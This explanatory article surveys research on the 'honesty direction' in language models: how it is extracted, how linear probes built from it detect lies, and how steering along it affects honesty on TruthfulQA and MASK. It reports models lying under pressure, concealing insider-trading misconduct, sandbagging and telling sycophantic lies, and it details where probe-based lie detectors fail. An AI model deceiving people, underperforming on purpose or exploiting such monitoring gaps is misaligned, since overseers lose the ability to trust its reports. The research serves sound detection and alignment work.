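# The honesty direction in language models: extraction, lie detection, steering and what it represents

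## What the honesty direction is and how it is extracted

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, works on those numbers, and turns the result back into text. The honesty direction is a pattern in the intermediate numbers that differs depending on whether the model is acting honestly or dishonestly. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) reported finding one with a small set of sentences and some standard statistics. They measured it while a model was writing, as a lie detector, and added it to the model's internal numbers to make its answers more honest. Their wider programme, representation engineering, focuses on patterns of this kind, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from its neurons and circuits up.

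### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that many later studies of honesty use, has 80 layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They form one vector per token at each layer. In a model of this size, each vector has several thousand components, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

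A direction is a vector in the same space as the model's activations. We score a set of activations along a direction by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them component by component and adding up the products. Each layer has its own honesty direction, which separates the model's activations when it is honest from those when it is dishonest. By convention, the honest activations score higher.

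A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations by a weighted sum of their components. The weights also form a direction, so the score is again a dot product, which takes very little compute. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that a probe needs one dot product per response and no extra pass through the model.

The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies.

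### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids asserting false statements, while an honest model asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

Suppose training has left a model believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a user asks for the capital and the model answers "Sydney", its answer is honest but false. If the same model is instructed to mislead the user and answers "Canberra", it is being dishonest even though the answer is true, because it believes the answer is wrong.

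A model can fail to be truthful either because it has the facts wrong or because it does not report what it believes. Checking its answers against an encyclopedia cannot distinguish these two failures, which is one reason to look inside the model. Deciding what counts as a belief in a language model is harder, and researchers mostly use a behavioural proxy. Al Zami and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, define a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

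### The extraction procedure

Zou and colleagues call their method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. They present a stimulus, record the language model's activations and fit a simple model to them. They apply LAT to concepts, such as utility or risk, and to functions, which are things a model does. For a concept, they ask the model how much of it a text contains and record the activations at the end of the question. They extract a separate direction for truthfulness this way, but they treat honesty as a function. For a function, they need one prompt under which the model performs it and another under which the model does not. They record activations at every token of the reply, reasoning that the model has to engage with the function each time it produces a token.

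The stimuli for honesty are true statements from a dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Take "The Earth completes one orbit around the Sun in about 365 days" as an illustration. The researchers put an instruction in the user's turn: "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world." They then place the statement in the model's turn, as though the model had written it. Next they run the same statement through the model again, this time with "a dishonest" in place of "an honest". The two inputs form a contrast pair, meaning that they are alike except for the property under study. (Anyone repeating the experiment should know that accounts of the wording differ. The 2023 appendix prints "dishonest", while von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give the original word as "untruthful".)

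At a given layer, the researchers record the activations at each token of the statement, although von Klinski and colleagues report that the original method leaves out the last five tokens. For each token, the researchers subtract the activations in the dishonest run from those in the honest run. Because the statement is worded identically in both runs, much of what the activations encode about its content should cancel, leaving whatever the change of instruction altered.

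They then scale every difference to length one, so that a few pairs with large gaps cannot dominate, and flip the sign of every second difference. Next they apply principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average from a set of points and finds the direction along which the points vary most. That direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector.

PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is honest, so the vector it returns may point toward honesty or dishonesty. Zou and colleagues use labels to check which orientation puts the training examples on the correct sides. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average scores of the two classes and reverses the vector if the positive class scores lower.

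The researchers repeat this procedure at every layer to get one reading vector per layer. Within a layer, they use the same vector at every token position. To score new text, they normalise its activations as they did during training and take the dot product with the vector. They say 5 to 128 stimuli are typically enough.

### A worked example

An example with four statements in two dimensions, instead of several thousand, shows the purpose of the seemingly arbitrary sign-flipping step. The horizontal coordinate represents the effect of the instruction, and the vertical coordinate mostly represents the statement's topic.

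| Statement | Honest | Dishonest | Difference | With alternating signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |

All four differences have the same length, so normalising them changes nothing important here. The signed differences average to (0, 0). Their horizontal components are all 2 or −2, so the horizontal variance is 4, and their vertical components are all 1 or −1, so the vertical variance is 1. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0). The honest activations score 3, 3, 4 and 4 along this direction and the dishonest ones score 1, 1, 2 and 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the classes without error.

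If we leave the signs alone, the four raw differences average to (2, 0). PCA begins by subtracting that average, which leaves (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). This removes the horizontal gap we wanted to find, because all the pairs shared it. PCA then returns (0, 1). The honest activations score 2, 5, 1 and 4 along that direction, and the dishonest ones score 1, 4, 2 and 5. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

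Let *m* be the average difference between honest and dishonest activations, and *C* the covariance matrix that describes how individual differences scatter around that average. PCA centres the data first, which removes *m*, so PCA on the raw differences depends only on *C*. Flipping the signs of half the differences makes their average roughly zero. Centring then removes almost nothing, and PCA works on *mm*ᵀ + *C*. The first principal component points roughly along *m* as long as *m* is large compared with the scatter. The signs don't have to alternate regularly. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random.

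Alternating the signs works only if the instruction's effect is large compared with the other variation between pairs. If the four differences were (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, −2), the instruction would still move every pair to the right, but by less than the pairs vary up and down. Even with alternating signs, PCA would then pick (0, 1), which doesn't capture the instruction's effect.

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because PCA itself uses no labels. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, objects that someone still has to build a dataset whose main axis of variation is the wanted concept, and that this is practically similar to having labels. The objection seems right for honesty, because the researchers write both instructions, know which one each example received, and use that knowledge to form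 the pairs and orient the vector.

### What the accuracy of over 90% measures

Zou and colleagues report that the resulting reading vector has an accuracy of over 90% on statements they had not used for extraction, where guessing would be right about half the time. This figure measures how often the vector correctly classified the model's activations by whether the prompt contained "an honest person" or "a dishonest person", not how often it detected lies. Zou and colleagues do not say which layer or cut-off they used to obtain it.

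The statements were true under both instructions, so the training data contain no false assertions. The researchers, not the model, chose the words. In the dishonest half of the data, a scientific fact follows an instruction to act as a liar.

The honest and dishonest halves use the same true sentences so that a direction cannot separate them by whether the sentences are true. If the dishonest half had consisted of false sentences, the result could have been a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones regardless of who asserts them.

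The drawback is that the honest and dishonest examples differ only in the instruction. Activations at later tokens carry information from earlier ones, so any lasting trace of the word "dishonest" would be enough for a good score. That trace might be a readiness to deceive, or just a record that the prompt asked for a certain kind of character. Von Klinski and colleagues raise this problem for several lie detectors, arguing that when the prompt perfectly predicts the label, a good result cannot show whether a detector tracks truth or only the difference between prompts.

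The vector still generalised to new statements, and Zou and colleagues themselves present the figure as evidence of generalisation within the training distribution. They then tested the vector on scenes where a model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. The basic method has remained in use. Al Zami and colleagues describe instruction pairs, which present the same statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction, as the standard training data for deception probes.

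### Principal component, difference of means or logistic regression

The simplest alternative to PCA is the difference of means, which subtracts the average dishonest activation from the average honest one. In the worked example this gives (3.5, 3) − (1.5, 3) = (2, 0), the same direction that PCA finds with alternating signs. The method doesn't require signs, an orientation step or pairs. It also works in the altered example where PCA failed, because the average difference there is (1, 0) however widely the pairs scatter.

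Logistic regression instead fits a linear probe to predict the labels as well as possible, and the probe's weights serve as the direction. The probe can use any component that helps separate the classes, which is useful for classification but risky when a component helps only by accident. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a 2025 detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that uses this method, with almost the same statements and instructions as in the 2023 work.

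Zou and colleagues compared methods for extracting a direction, but they used the concept of utility (roughly, how pleasant a described situation is), not honesty. Logistic regression classified most accurately, yet strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best over the full set of tests, and PCA also did well. A direction that accurately detects a property may therefore be ineffective for changing it.

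Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for the difference of means. They show that if the same vector is added to every negative example, the mean of the differences between paired examples brings the negatives closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. They also tested the methods on seven behaviours of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. In multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the steered model's accuracy was 90% with the difference of means, 82% with a classifier and 68% with PCA. The difference of means did best on all seven behaviours in that format, but the classifier did better than it on three when the model answered freely.

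This is limited evidence about the honesty direction for two reasons. None of the seven behaviours was honesty, and Im and Li's formula for PCA on differences does not include alternating signs. They point out that PCA fails when every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because the differences don't vary. This is true of the raw differences, but with alternating signs the data would consist of that vector and its opposite, and PCA would recover it perfectly.

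The results in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) call for similar caution. The paper compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. Difference of means and linear probes were among the best at detecting a concept, while LAT did better than chance but worse than both. However, the paper's version of LAT pairs examples at random, so many pairs contain two examples of the same class and carry no signal about the concept. PCA's task is much easier with matched instruction pairs.

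For honesty, the closest comparison comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used logistic regression to fit a direction to honest and dishonest replies whose activations formed well-separated clusters, and they report that this direction is close to the difference of means at every layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence for steering data in general. Datasets that separate well along the difference of means also tend to separate well along the logistic-regression direction, although the difference of means need not be the best separator.

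So where the two groups lie far apart, the choice of formula probably matters less than the choice of data. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average. They had far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, and they attribute the bad runs to samples that happened to share "other superficial features", which the first principal component then picked up. These runs extracted truthfulness directions from question-and-answer sets, but the same reasoning applies to honesty. Al Zami and colleagues note that for probes in general, many different directions fit the training set when there are fewer examples than dimensions. More statements would make chance similarities less likely, but would not remove a superficial difference that all the pairs share, and every pair in the honesty data differs by the same word in the same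 sentence.

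## Detecting lies with the direction

### The 2023 detector

Zou and colleagues' lie detector scores every token of a reply along the honesty directions of the middle 20 layers, where those directions best separated honest from dishonest activations. It flips the sign of each score, so that a higher number means less honesty, and adds the 20 scores for each token. The totals show where in a sentence the apparent dishonesty rises.

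In one of the researchers' examples, the model plays a student who got a D− and threw out the teacher's gradebook before the teacher could enter the grade. The teacher asks the students to report their own grades, and the model truthfully answers that it would say D−. At the token for the grade, the model gives D a probability of only 39.8%, with 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A. The reply is truthful because the model always outputs its most likely token. If it sampled from these probabilities, it would claim a better grade about 60% of the time. When the researchers add that the student can't afford a bad grade, the model says it would claim a B+, and the detector's readings go up.

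The detector also fires when the model is only discussing a lie, such as when it mentions the temptation to claim a better grade or explains why a B+ wouldn't look suspicious. Zou and colleagues conclude that it picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves. It could also be responding to the topic of dishonesty. The example can't settle this, because even in the second reply the model tells the user that the B+ is a lie, so it isn't deceiving them.

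Zou and colleagues say the detector also responded to hallucinations and misleading statements, but they supported this with a set of examples and left a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

### False alarms on honest text

A researcher outside the original team later rebuilt the detector for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to find out what else would trigger it. The method was nearly the same, except that a classifier set each layer's weight.

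The detector distinguished lies from facts well. On a scale where 1 is fully honest, about three quarters of the tokens scored below 0.1 when the model lied on request, and about three quarters scored above 0.8 when it stated a fact on request. The detector also scored invented answers, such as the ingredients of a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion", clearly lower than answers to real questions.

It also fired on a lot of harmless text, including short stories, correct code and simple reasoning. It fired little while the model wrote a program to print "hello world" ten times, but more when the phrase was "do as i say". Replacing dollars with made-up "qubiots" in a subtraction problem was enough to trigger it. It fired when the researcher made the model answer "No" to "Do you like dogs?", but not when the answer was "Yes". The researcher suggested that it was detecting anything other than the recall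 of familiar facts.

The researcher helped with one of these problems by adding training pairs that contrasted fiction with lies and treated the fiction as honest. PCA and the difference of means failed on the enlarged dataset, but logistic regression found a direction that still caught lies and no longer flagged stories. The false alarms on code and reasoning remained. The pattern also varied between models. On Microsoft's Phi-3, the detector mostly ignored fiction and reasoning, but it also failed to flag invented answers.

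About a year after the original work, a larger test gave a more favourable result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in the team's test scenarios. However, it fired far less on ordinary replies unrelated to deception, which suggested to the team that it might partly be detecting text about deception.

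### Five kinds of lie

Al Zami and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on a wider range of lies. They fitted a logistic-regression probe to Llama-3.3-70B's activations on 550 examples from the 2023 pairs, half honest and half dishonest. They took the activations at layer 40, the middle of the model, and averaged them over each reply's tokens. They tested the probe on data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the models wrote themselves.

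Two of its datasets use questions about hazardous subjects. In harm-pressure choice, the model lies by picking a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In the harm-pressure knowledge report, a user states a harmful intent and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. The table compares the AUROC of the new probe with that of the benchmark's own probe, which also uses the 2023 pairs but reads layer 20.

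| Dataset | How the model lies | Lies / all examples | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its usual self-description | 167 / 267 | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks an answer it would not normally give | 134 / 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing an answer it knows | 139 / 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading | Conceals its misconduct as a stock trader | 423 / 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.338 |
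| Instructed deception | Answers falsely because its instructions call for deception | 3,045 / 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Mean | | | 0.682 | 0.778 |

The layer-40 probe is excellent on both instructed deception and the convincing game, though only the first resembles its training data. The UK AI Security Institute had released more answers from the same model, and the probe did equally well on these, scoring 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers. So a direction trained only on true sentences and two instructions can detect many lies that a model composes itself.

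But changing the layer can turn a good detector into one that scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On false denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. On insider trading, the probe works at layer 20 but fails at layer 40. Someone monitoring a model wouldn't know in advance which kind of lie to expect, so they couldn't pick the right layer for it. Combining layers, as the 2023 detector does, helps somewhat. When Al Zami and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 layers, its mean AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.807.

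### Good rankings with few detections

The layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on false denials of knowledge, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. This is possible because AUROC compares the lies only with honest answers from the same dataset, whereas the benchmark sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

Suppose honest answers about hazardous subjects get dishonesty scores between 1 and 2, and lies get scores between 3 and 4. Every lie scores above every honest answer, so the AUROC is 1. But if the top 1% of ordinary replies score above 5, a threshold of 5 catches none of the lies. Adding the same amount to every score in the hazardous dataset would leave its AUROC unchanged, but could raise the detection rate from 0% to 100%.

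One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each dataset using its own honest answers. If the threshold flags 1% of those answers, the probe catches 32% of the lies on average. It catches 53% if we accept false alarms on 5% of honest answers, and 66% if we accept them on 10%. This remedy requires answers from each setting that are known to be honest, which may be hard to get for a new kind of lie.

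Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when lies are rare. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a detector with these figures would flag about 30 honest replies for every lie it caught, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The detector might still be useful for choosing which replies to give a slower check that uses more resources.

Results on other models were mixed. Probes trained on the same pairs had a mean AUROC of 0.783 on Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.766 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, close to the Llama result. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B the figure was 0.498, which is chance. With 1% of each dataset's honest answers flagged, the probe caught 28% of lies on Gemma, 13% on Mistral and 2% on Qwen. (Each model has a different selection of the five datasets, so these averages aren't strictly comparable.)

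Al Zami and colleagues also ran the probe on data from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition whose test sets came from models fine-tuned or prompted to lie. The probe averaged 0.784 on the eight of ten datasets that the researchers could read, with results ranging from 0.505 to 0.895. That average would have placed it fifth among the 30 published entries, which is impressive for a single dot product. The best entry averaged 0.868. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

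### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The dataset of false denials allows a simple shortcut, because 125 of its 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, barely below the probe's 0.936.

To remove the shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The text of the reply can't distinguish the two groups, which differ in whether the model knew the answer.

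The lies and honest denials still follow different questions, and activations at the reply carry information about the question, so even an arbitrary direction may separate the two groups to some extent. The researchers measured this by scoring the replies along 1,000 random directions. On Llama, the middle 95% of the results extended up to 0.733, so a detector has to exceed that, rather than 0.5, to provide much evidence that it responds to lying.

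Al Zami and colleagues compared the probe with two kinds of direction that need no labelled lies. The first is a persona direction, the difference between a model's average activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built one from eight deceptive roles, including a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, including an archivist and a fact-checker. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for larger models, then made a second version that added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts.

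On the full benchmark, the widened persona direction did better than the probe on Llama. Its mean AUROC was 0.899, and it caught 47% of lies when it flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. On the UK institute's data it scored 0.977, about the same as the probe. But the added roles may not explain the gain from widening. When the researchers built persona directions from randomly chosen roles and widened them with more random roles, about one in six gained as much.

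The second kind, the knowledge direction, is meant to track what the model knows. The researchers took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials of knowledge into the model's reply after every question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. Both sets of questions have the same replies, so the direction can't rely on how a reply is worded.

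The next table gives the AUROC of each method on replies with identical wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the 2023 pairs | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Original persona direction | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Widened persona direction | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
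| Upper end of the random range | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Lies / honest denials | 78 / 112 | 494 / 729 | 435 / 128 | 34 / 85 |

On Llama, neither persona direction does better than the best random directions. A third persona direction, built only from the ten added roles, makes the reason fairly clear. It detects claims of ignorance, whether or not they are true. At the benchmark's threshold, it flags 88% of the lies in the full dataset of false denials, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flags none of the honest answers in which the model says it does know.

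The probe does better, scoring 0.779 on Llama. This is above the random range and statistically level with the knowledge direction, so the probe's success on false denials isn't only a matter of wording. But when the researchers included all 125 lies and 135 honest answers that deny knowledge in any words, the probe's score fell to 0.593, well within the random range. The knowledge direction scored 0.728, at the upper end of that range.

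Mistral is the exception to the finding about personas, because the original persona direction scores above the random range there. On Qwen, only the knowledge direction does, and narrowly. On Gemma, no method clearly beats the random directions, but the test has only 34 lies, too few to be conclusive. Persona directions can also fail outright, as on Qwen, where the widened one averaged 0.441 over the benchmark datasets. Poor role-play doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. A judge model had found Qwen fully in character in only 28% of its role-play replies, but the direction still did worse than ordinary probes after a new prompt raised that share to 69%.

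The knowledge direction isn't a general lie detector either. On Llama, it caught only 21% of lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, and on Gemma it ranked instructed lies below honest answers. It is also unclear whether it measures knowledge, because the two sets of questions used to build it differ enough in topic and form that a text classifier can tell them apart 95% of the time. A second version with more closely matched questions gave almost the same result on Llama. But the honest denials in the test concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know, whereas the direction was built using questions that have no available answer. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with the direction measuring what the model knows but do not establish that it does.

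### Attempts at better transfer

Other training data can produce the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on wrong ones. A direction separated their activations almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that earlier and new probes both missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

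Lie detectors that don't use directions can have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only about 0.70–0.75 on new kinds, little better than asking a model without this training. The labels are open to dispute, since a second check changed about a quarter of them.

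One proposed remedy is to give a probe fewer inputs, so that it has fewer accidental differences to learn. Mahadik and Skapars reduce each reply to three numbers, its scores along the three directions in which the persona averages vary most, and train a probe on those persona coordinates. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets on Llama 3.2-3B, but Al Zami and colleagues found that the result didn't carry over directly to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. On datasets not used in training, probes using coordinates from the original personas had an average AUROC of 0.639, against 0.732 for probes using the full activations. With ten added personas, the figure rose from 0.639 to 0.866, so the choice of personas seems to matter a great deal.

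Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for useful coordinates in the training data. They ran PCA on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B during role-play and had a second language model describe what each of the first 100 components seemed to represent. They then trained a probe on the 19 components that the second model judged most likely to carry over to other kinds of deception. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

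Yoo and Skapars instead used labelled examples of the target lies to choose the components, while still training the probe on role-play. The probe then reached 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The activations therefore contained much more usable information about sandbagging than the ordinary probe had found, but locating it required labelled examples of the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

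## Steering a model toward honesty

A lie detector reads a model's activations without changing them, so even an accurate one shows only that a direction correlates with a behaviour. An honesty direction might reflect that the prompt mentioned dishonesty, for example, without influencing what the model writes next. Steering tests for this influence by shifting the activations along the direction and checking whether the replies change.

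Zou and colleagues treat accurate classification as evidence of correlation, and a change in behaviour after manipulation as evidence of cause. Their tests on utility showed that accurate classification doesn't guarantee an effect on behaviour. Truth directions that work across many subjects also tend to steer poorly.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

The basic operation adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

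h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at one token and layer, v is the direction, and α sets the strength. If v has length one, the activation's score along v rises by exactly α, and its components at right angles to v stay the same. A negative α pushes the model toward dishonesty. Later layers work from the altered vector, so the change can affect everything after it.

Zou and colleagues steered a model both toward and away from honesty using a question about the world's highest mountain. Without steering, the model correctly named Mount Everest, but it lied when they subtracted the honesty vectors. It also lied when the prompt told it to, and adding the vectors restored the correct answer. One of the false replies placed the highest mountain in the United States. The researchers say that adding the vectors worked in every case, but they did not measure a success rate. In *Representation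 Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) made Llama-2-13b-chat more honest or less honest by adding positive or negative multiples of honesty vectors, and got a similar effect by fine-tuning the vectors into the model.

### The 2023 scores on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues ran a larger test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two Llama-2 chat models.

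| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA fine-tuning | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The fixed reading vector is the same for every question. The researchers extracted it from general instruction-following data, using the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer".

A contrast vector is specific to one input. The researchers run that input under both prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference to the activations in the ordinary run. Steering an early layer changes the activations in later layers, so they steer the layers in order, recomputing the difference at each one after altering those before it. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

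LoRRA (Low-Rank Representation Adaptation) does that extra computation during training instead. The researchers attach small trainable matrices to the model's attention weights, which control how information passes between tokens. For each training example, they compute a target, h + αc, where c is the contrast vector, and train the matrices to bring the model's activations as close to the target as possible. They can then merge the matrices into the model so that it runs at its normal speed.

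The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from contrast vectors, which raised the 13B model's score from 35.9 to 54.0. The fixed vector gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the smaller one. Only the fixed vector tests whether one direction can control honesty across questions, because a contrast vector can carry information about the particular question and its possible answers. The contrast vectors' success is therefore weaker evidence for a general honesty direction.

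A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more honest. Zou and colleagues argue that it does here, because a truthfulness direction read from the 13B model's activations picked the correct option up to 54.2% of the time, far more often than the model itself did. They infer that the model knew many answers it wasn't giving. That is reasonable, but the test checks answers against facts, not against the model's beliefs. If a model believes Sydney is Australia's capital, steering it to answer "Canberra" would raise its score while making it less honest. A model may also give a misconception the highest probability only because people repeat it so often, in which case steering could raise the score without correcting a lie.

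### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *The MASK Benchmark* by measuring what a model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They give the model a prompt that pressures it to lie about the proposition, then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent. A second language model converts the replies into definite answers, and a program compares them. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is true.

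Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

MASK also has weaknesses. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the proportion of lies, so a model can raise its score by becoming evasive. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Many prompts also give the model a role, and researchers dispute whether a falsehood told in character is a lie.

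### A direction from the model's own deceptions

Herbster and colleagues report some of the strongest steering results on MASK. They built their direction from 50 scenarios in which a model has to account for its own failure. In one, the system prompt (the operator's background instructions) describes a security flaw the model missed while reviewing code, and a user affected by the failure then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the system prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

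The model writes its own reply to each version, so the dishonest replies contain actual deception, including deception by omission, which the 2023 data lacked. The researchers average the activations over each reply's tokens and fit a logistic regression to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. However, the instruction still perfectly predicts the label, and the replies now also differ in whether they admit the failure.

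Logistic regression gives both a direction and a boundary between the two groups. Let v be the direction scaled to length one, ρ = h · v a token's score along it, and m the boundary. Let d be the gap between the average scores of the honest and dishonest replies. Uniform steering changes every token by the same amount:

h′ = h + αdv

The researchers' two selective methods change a token only if ρ < m, meaning that it falls on the dishonest side. Target steering moves it to a fixed score *s*:

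h′ = h + (*s* − ρ)v, where *s* = μ + ασ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies' scores. Mirror steering moves the token across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Suppose dishonest replies average 2, honest replies average 6 and the boundary is at 4. The table shows where three tokens end up under each method at mild settings (α is 1 for uniform and mirror steering and 0 for target steering).

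| Score before steering | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3.9 | 7.9 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

All three methods treat the clearly dishonest token alike. Uniform steering also shifts the token that was already honest. Target steering changes the borderline token a lot, while mirror steering barely changes it.

In practice, the researchers needed much stronger steering. With their best settings for Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 26 of 80, they added four times the gap in uniform steering and set the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. In mirror steering, they used α = 4, which moves a token from one unit below the boundary to seven units above it.

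### Gains in honesty and losses in ability

Herbster and colleagues tested these settings on 112 new scenarios with the dishonest instruction in place, and a judge model scored the replies' honesty from 0 to 100. They then tested the same settings on MASK and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty in new scenarios | MASK (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
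| Uniform | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

The MASK result is impressive because the researchers built the direction from different scenarios and didn't retune it. The gains were largest when the model had to report facts it knew or was given in the prompt, and smaller for tasks such as writing statistics.

Target steering produced the most honesty, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points. Ordinary text from exam questions tends to score near or below the honesty boundary on Llama, so the method makes large changes to tokens that have nothing to do with lying. A judge also compared the steered and unsteered models' replies to everyday requests, where a 50% win rate for the steered model would mean no loss. The steered model won about 9% of the time under target or uniform steering and about 42% under mirror steering. Mirror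 steering therefore looks like the better compromise on Llama. Target steering didn't cause this damage on Qwen3.6-27B, but the best layer was proportionally deeper, so anyone using the method on a new model has to search for the right settings again.

The researchers got the figures for the new scenarios by steering every token, including those in the prompt. When they steered only the reply's tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, much of the effect may come from making the model ignore an instruction to deceive, which is useful but narrower than making it more honest in general.

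Steering can also make a model repeat itself in long conversations. In 20 scenarios, some based on corporate scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, a simulated user asked about a different part of a cover-up in each of five turns. All three methods kept the model about as honest as an instruction to be honest did, but under uniform steering it increasingly repeated its own sentences and phrases. Mirror steering added little repetition, and target steering fell in between.

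### Lies that no instruction asked for

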